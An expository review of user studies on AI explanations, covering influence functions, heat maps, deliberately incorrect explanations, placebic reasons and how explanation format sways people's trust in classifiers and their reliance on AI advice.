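The most influential training examples can be very different from the most similar ones, because influence also depends on an example's label, how badly the model fits it, and whether other examples would make up for its absence. An odd example that the model fits badly can therefore have a large effect. Koh and Liang show this with a model that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Many training sevens made the model less confident that a new seven was a seven, because they were very different from it by the model's measure,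 although a pixel comparison would have counted all of them as support.

When Koh and Liang removed training digits one at a time and retrained a simple model, the loss changed about as much as the influence formula had predicted. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed influence on a simpler model trained to imitate each network. The simpler models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the networks. Influence is closer than similarity to what people usually mean by the reason for a prediction, but here it partly describes the simpler model rather than the network.

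The recipient can't see any of this, because she is shown a few labeled training images in either case. To learn from them that the model relies on the tag, she would have to start with a tagged X-ray and notice that the influential X-rays are tagged too. For the models that depended on a mark, the influential images more often had it. They also came more often from the same category as the new image, which Adebayo and colleagues warn could give people false confidence in a faulty model. For example, an engineer who sees a child's hand explained by other children's hands may think the model is working well.

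### What 200 people recommended

The researchers then gave explanations to 200 people, who judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. By their own account, 30 were researchers in the field, 21 were practitioners, 50 were very familiar with it, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

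Only some participants learned beforehand that a model might rely on spurious signals. A control group saw only the model's predictions, while other participants also saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, or results from TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag, that someone has defined with example pictures. It resembles the pathologists' sliders, but it is used to test a model rather than to steer a search.

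These are the median recommendations. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as statistically significant, apparently compared with the control group.

| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: model relying on a mark | Told: normal model | Told: model relying on a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
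| TCAV results | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't been told about the mark, because no group's median rating showed a clear rejection of the faulty model. In practical terms this is right, since a 3 is the middle of the scale and an engineer with no firm opinion might well approve the model for use in a hospital.

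The explanations did have some effect on people who hadn't been told. Without explanations, they gave both models a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still gave the normal model a 4 but gave the faulty one a 3, so they apparently noticed something, though not enough to reject the model. With influential images, they gave both models a 3, so they seem to have become more doubtful about models in general. Anyone who saw only the faulty model's ratings would have thought that all three explanations worked equally well.

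Warning people about what might be wrong helped less than one would expect. The paper singles out TCAV because people who had been warned gave the faulty model a 2. But they also gave the normal model a 3, so the gap was still one point. The warning seems to have made them more cautious about both models but no better at telling them apart. With SmoothGrad, the warning did not change the medians.

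One-point differences between medians are also easy to overinterpret. In the control group, people who had been told rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, although they had no explanation that could have made it look better. The paper also doesn't report medians by experience, so the 99 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning may have done better or worse than the rest.

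More seriously, the paper never states whether the dogs in the user study carried the planted mark. If they did, the heat maps could have pointed to it, "unknown" means only that nobody had mentioned it, and the result would be a finding about readers. If they didn't, no heat map could have highlighted the mark, and people had to notice something odd about the maps of ordinary dogs. The result would then mostly be about what a heat map can show.

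According to the paper, its design follows an earlier study by the same group, in which the test images carried the mark. This makes the first reading more likely but doesn't confirm it.

### Judging by the label or by the map

The earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and used the same kind of scale to rate whether the model was ready for sale.

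The researchers trained one model normally, a second on photographs in which each breed had its own background, and a third on randomly assigned labels. In the second model's training photographs, every Chihuahua appeared against a blue sky and every pug on a highway. The researchers also scrambled the last layer of a fourth model and tested the normal model on breeds that were not in its training data. The table shows the median ratings for the first three.

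| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that people relied mainly on the model's predictions, not on the heat maps. That was true of the model with random labels, the scrambled model and the unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases the labels were visibly wrong, so testers could reject the model without a heat map, for example when they saw a pug labelled "Saint Bernard".

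The labels gave people no such clue about the model that relied on backgrounds, since each dog in the test stood in front of the background its breed had in training. With each kind of map, most participants said their reason was that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, they also leaned against selling the model. So people used the labels when those were enough and the maps otherwise. This is a sensible way to test a classifier, and a more encouraging result than the paper's summary suggests.

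This still doesn't prove that the maps helped, because every participant saw one. The kind of map also mattered. With integrated gradients, the average rating was 3.05 for the faulty model and 2.81 for the normal one, so people were no better at spotting the fault than by guessing. Ratings also varied more for the faulty model than for the others, and some people recommended it.

Adebayo and colleagues add that their result may depend on the subject matter, because participants could see for themselves whether the predicted breed was right. Participants had also studied a short guide to the ten breeds, which are easier to tell apart than an Eskimo dog and a malamute. A patient can't check the label on her X-ray, so she might pay more attention to the heat map, although she can't judge the heat map well either.

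### Why the snow was easier to find

An engineer may miss the hospital tag even though the students spotted the snow, because their situations differ. Snow was visible in half of the students' ten photographs, so the explanations could highlight it. It was in the background rather than on the animal, and both of the classifier's mistakes were consistent with relying on snow. The students also knew what a wolf looks like and had learned in their courses that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns.

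Without the snow, LIME could only have highlighted the animal and whatever else was in the picture. The cause-for-concern measure describes that situation. When an X-ray has no tag, a model that depends on tags has to base its answer on something else, so its map can show the bones. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. The first shows that people can recognise a visible mark when an explanation points to it. The second suggests that they can't count on discovering a mark if it is absent from their examples or if they wouldn't notice it even when it was present.

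Adebayo and colleagues therefore advised in 2022 that anyone who suspects a model relies on a mark should explain its predictions on images that contain the mark, using the explanation for the category that the mark belongs to. A developer can create such images by pasting tags onto X-rays, but even explaining images that contained the blur wasn't enough to detect a model's reliance on it.

A patient gets one map of her own film, so she can't choose the image or the category. If the film has no tag, the map can't reveal that the model relies on tags. If the map highlights a tag, she might notice and ask about it, but the maps of normal models sometimes highlighted the tag too. Her hospital could get better evidence without an explanation method, by covering the tag and running the model again.

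## Explanations made less correct on purpose

A heat map that highlights a hospital's tag may be a correct explanation of a faulty model. An explanation can also be incorrect when the model is sound. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from cloudiness in a patient's lower right lung while the heat map highlights the upper right lung. Does the patient notice the error, and does it matter if she doesn't?

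The patient might notice that the map doesn't match what the model did. The map might instead mislead her into believing something false about the model or accepting a diagnosis she should have questioned. Or she might lose trust in the software for another reason, perhaps because the highlighted area isn't where her chest hurts. A low trust rating can't show whether she noticed the mismatch or just disliked the picture, so experiments need other measures too. Researchers also need to know how correct each explanation is, which they can only estimate for a real model.

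### Heat maps moved off their target

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by inventing both the data and the classifier. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves, and showed them a heat map marking the part of each curve that had supposedly influenced the classification.

Each curve had 200 points and started as a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a random amount at every step. The researchers then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place. An added peak put the curve in class A, and an added valley in class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without the heat map. The supposed AI was not a trained model and always gave the class determined by the added peak or valley, so the researchers knew which 30 points a correct map should highlight.

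The study used unlabelled curves because nobody has prior knowledge of them. People can often classify a bird or a dog just by looking at it, so they may do well even with a bad explanation.

The researchers made a map less correct by moving the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent. At 70 per cent, it covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered and nine that didn't. All the maps had similar noise and blur, so the less correct ones looked just as convincing. Participants couldn't read the answer directly from even a fully correct map, because they still had to see whether it marked a peak or a valley and work out what each one meant.

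Each participant saw maps of only one level of correctness. They practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 curves, seeing its actual answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average share of right predictions | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
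| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

People whose maps overlapped by 70 or 55 per cent did significantly worse than people with fully correct maps, and the 70 per cent group also did significantly worse than the 85 per cent group. The average was 0.066 lower at 85 per cent than at 100 per cent, but this comparison was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017.

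Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the 70 and 55 per cent groups. They had decided in advance that a drop of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, would be large enough to matter, and they could rule out a drop of that size. They suggest a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. But the 70 per cent group was already close to guessing, so scores had little room to fall further. In an easier task, the step from 70 to 55 per cent might have mattered.

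### People who learned and people who didn't

The averages do not show how much participants differed. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With an overlap of 70 or 55 per cent, nobody got more than 15 right. The faulty maps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Those who learned did so quickly, and the average for the group with fully correct maps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice curve. No other group's average became reliably above chance during practice.

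A fully correct map was not enough for most people. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 named the peaks and valleys. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve. Among the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, because abstract shapes are hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the colours, writing for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and did not connect them with the curve underneath.

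Seventeen people in the 85 per cent group named the right rule, slightly more than the 14 in the fully correct group, but only eight of the 17 predicted well, compared with 12 of the 14. One possible reason is that the test curves had displaced maps too, so someone who knew that peaks meant class A could still look at the wrong peak. The test scores therefore combine the effect of bad maps on learning the rule with their effect on applying it. At 70 and 55 per cent, hardly anyone named the rule, so most people probably failed to learn it. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have given everyone fully correct maps in the test.

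It is also unclear whether the bad maps misled people or just failed to help them, because no group worked without a map. Such a group would probably have scored close to chance, since people could learn so little from the curves alone, and the groups with the worst maps didn't score below chance. Judged by scores, the bad maps seem to have been less helpful than correct ones but no worse than no explanation. They may still have given people false ideas, since most people who saw them named a wrong rule, but so did most people who saw correct maps.

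The result may not carry over to a patient with an X-ray. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and a third reported a technical background, so they were probably better prepared than most patients. The maps had only one kind of error, a sideways shift, whereas real methods can scatter colour over the whole image or favour bright edges. It is also unknown where Grad-CAM would fall on this scale, because tests on real models don't measure overlap with a known region. Finally, the simulated AI was always right, so a correct map showed both what the model relied on and the evidence for the right answer, which a map can't do when the model relies on a hospital's tag.

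### Feeling that one understands

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations. Among those shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, although almost nobody in these two groups could predict the AI's answers.

Confidence did fall, but this doesn't show that people noticed the flaw, because Baer and colleagues didn't ask them whether the maps were correct. A simpler explanation is that people who keep making wrong predictions during practice feel less sure of understanding the AI, and they may blame the task or themselves instead of the map. Each person also saw only one level of correctness, so they had no better map for comparison.

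Self-ratings tracked performance only when the maps were fully correct. In that group, the correlations between the five ratings and the share of right predictions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. The weak correlations in the 70 and 55 per cent groups are unsurprising, because scores were so close to chance that many of the differences between people were probably luck. Those in the 85 per cent group are more informative, because some people predicted well and others didn't, but most of the ratings didn't distinguish them.

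Even with fully correct maps, the ratings were informative mainly for people who did well. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.33 among people who got at least 16 curves right, and between −0.15 and 0.10 among the rest. These groups had only 23 and 28 people, so the figures are imprecise, but they fit the illusion of explanatory depth among the private lenders. They also suggest that asking patients whether they understood an explanation is least useful when the explanation is faulty.

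### Birds with explanations that don't fit

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied incorrect explanations in a task where people do have prior knowledge. They recruited 136 people, many through birdwatching and conservation groups, and used a short test to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant named the species of 12 birds in photographs, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI named half of the birds correctly.

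Some participants saw the three training photographs that the model represented as most similar, without their labels. Others saw a generated sentence, such as one describing a bird with a yellow belly and a grey head. The researchers counted a sentence as incorrect if it misdescribed the species the AI predicted, and counted the photographs as incorrect if at least two showed other species. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

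An explanation can be incorrect in this sense and still be true of the model. The search compared the model's own lists of numbers, so those three birds may really have been the closest to the warbler. In another case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three neighbours were Tennessee warblers. This explanation was incorrect by the study's definition, but it was the best clue that the AI had made a mistake. The experiment therefore tests the effect of explanations that don't fit the prediction, rather than explanations that misstate how the model made it.

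When the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, photographs that fitted the prediction made people more likely to switch to the right answer, and this effect was stronger for non-experts. There was borderline evidence that the fit of sentences also mattered more to non-experts. A non-expert who sees three birds that look nothing like the one in the picture has good reason to doubt the prediction, but in these cases the doubt led them to reject a correct answer.

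The results are harder to interpret when the AI was wrong. Morrison and colleagues write that participants stuck to their own correct answers more often when the photographs fitted the prediction, but the coefficient in their analysis has the opposite sign. If the coefficient is right, three photographs of the wrong species made people more likely to give up a right answer. That would agree with the experiment on dog breeds, where similar pictures from the predicted category made the AI's mistakes more convincing.

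This result applies almost entirely to experts. Non-experts named only about 6% to 8% of the birds correctly on their own, so they rarely had a correct answer to abandon. With the AI's help, they scored 45.83% with sentences and 43.00% with photographs, below the 50% they would have scored by copying every one of its answers. Experts did better than the AI alone.

The tone of the explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. Some explanations said that the bird was "definitely" or "clearly" a certain species, and others that it "might be" one.

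A misleading explanation can also do harm after people stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task, both while they worked with the AI and when they worked alone afterwards. The participants had presumably learned something false about the buildings. A patient could similarly come away with a wrong idea of what pneumonia looks like, even if the diagnosis was right.

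### Telling people how correct the explanation is

Recipients who can't see whether an explanation is correct could be told how correct it is. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The researchers drew highlighted regions on images by hand and gave each one a correctness score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. The participants had learned that the score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation's simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model, so a LIME explanation with a score of 0.95 would agree with the model on 95 of 100 altered copies.

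The highlighted region was either relevant or irrelevant to the task. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). In one task, the model had to tell pneumonia from pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Unlike the doctors, the students were laypeople in the subject. The table shows how much the average recommendation changed, with an asterisk for significant results.

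| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| High score instead of low, relevant region | +0.32 | +0.82 |
| High score instead of low, irrelevant region | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, high score | +0.23 | +1.81* |
| Relevant region instead of irrelevant, low score | 0 | +1.11* |

Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on how faithful an explanation is, while experts base theirs on whether it agrees with what they know. The evidence about experts is strong. In a second task, the researchers taught both groups to tell two butterfly species apart. Both groups then relied on the highlighted region and largely ignored the score.

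The evidence about lay people is much weaker. The students hardly responded to the score on the X-rays, and the doctors responded to it more than the students did when the region was relevant. The only significant effect of the score came from a third task, telling male from female butterflies. The researchers had taught this task only to the students, so the doctors were the lay people, and a high score raised their recommendation by 0.80 points when the region was irrelevant. However, some students said they had used the score for the lungs, one of them because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". With about 20 people in each comparison, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

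The right response is also debatable. Participants knew that every model was 97% accurate, and a bad explanation doesn't make an accurate model worse, so a student who ignored a low score when recommending the model may have reasoned well. The doctors' reaction is harder to defend. When the score was 0.05, they had good reason to disregard the highlighted region, because it gave almost no information about what the model had used. But they still lost trust in the model when the region was irrelevant, marking it down by more than a point.

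Participants in this study could tell from the score that an explanation was incorrect, so they did not have to notice it themselves. A patient would need someone to calculate such a score, explain it and tell her what to do with it.

### Explanations without content

People may accept a reason that contains no information, which researchers call a placebic reason, after the placebo pill. In 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told only that the person had to make copies. With 20 pages, the placebic reason no longer helped, so people seem to examine a reason more carefully when more depends on it.

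Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals, with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported similar levels of trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. But the groups were too small to establish that the two have the same effect, and the study measured trust, not whether people made worse decisions. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it. People can mistake an empty sentence for a reason if they don't read it closely, but they notice at once that something is wrong when a heat map highlights an empty corner of a photograph.

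An explanation can also be plausible without coming from the model. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) collected explanations from 40 people, whose tasks included highlighting words in a text that supported an answer to a question about it. Another 136 people then judged an AI's answers, with highlights made either by people or by methods such as integrated gradients. The human highlights overlapped little with the machine's, but participants found them more helpful. This makes sense if participants were looking for the words that supported the answer. But there was no more reason to expect the human highlights to show what the model had used than to expect it of the map of the most prominent object in a photograph.

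Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally performed worse. Pafla and colleagues had set the AI to be wrong half the time, which gave suspicious people an advantage they would lose with a better AI. The explanations from integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest scores. The differences in performance between the groups were not significant, so they don't show that lower-rated explanations improve performance. But as in the experiments with meals, people's approval of the explanations was a poor guide to how well they performed.

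### Misreading a correct highlight

Even a fully correct explanation can mislead readers. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. The shade of red on each word indicated its supposed importance to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

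The researchers had assigned the shades at random. They wanted to know how people read the colours, whatever a model had done, so anything that changed the ratings apart from the colours would be a distortion. The depth of the colour had by far the strongest effect, which means that people mostly read the display as intended. But other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of a word, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
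- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly judging what mattered to them.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

One worker gave a full stop a 3 although it was clearly red, explaining that they didn't see why it would be important. In a sense the worker had noticed a flaw, since the colour was meaningless. But they were comparing the highlight with their own idea of a good reason, and the same reasoning would lead someone to dismiss a correct explanation of a model that did rely on full stops.

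Word length also distorted the ratings in a second study with 25 German speakers and a different task, and in a third with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues later found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that how important a word seems also depends on how the words next to it are marked.

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars above the words, which gave short and long words the same amount of space and removed the effect of word length. They also adjusted the colours to compensate for the expected errors, which removed the drift over time but replaced one distortion by word length with another. Most of the other effects remained. A better display can correct some misreadings, but it can't make people set aside their own opinion of which words matter.

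These distortions add to any error in the explanation itself. A method may correctly give two words the same score, and the reader may still think the longer one counted for more. Tests that compare the explanation only with the model can't detect this misreading.

### The same scores as colours, bars or sentences

The form of an explanation may also affect whether people follow wrong advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of the student's grades, debts and family background, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw how much each item had counted towards it, as coloured highlights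 in the table, a bar chart or text.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about five times as high with bar charts and six and a half times as high with text, while highlights made no significant difference. These estimates are very uncertain, and the odds for text could plausibly have been from two to almost 22 times as high.

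The text was especially persuasive to people who had no experience with AI. They switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text made them compliant without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and in 36.9% when it was wrong. They were harder to mislead, but also rejected about half of the correct suggestions.

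We can't conclude from Spillner and colleagues' study that words persuade people more than colours do, because the researchers tested the highlights in one round and the charts and texts in another. In the first round, they fixed the suggestions in advance and worked backwards to scores that fitted them. In the second, a trained model made the suggestions and SHAP supplied the scores, so the groups differed in more than the form of the explanation. The comparison between charts and texts avoids this problem, and their effects were similar. The analysis was also exploratory, because the researchers had planned the study to answer other questions.

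The researchers changed their plans after an attention test failed in the second round. They had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. These people did about as well at the task as people in an earlier laboratory study, so they weren't simply careless. The instruction appeared with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. They had little reason to read an explanation for something they already believed, so they would have missed even an obvious error in it.
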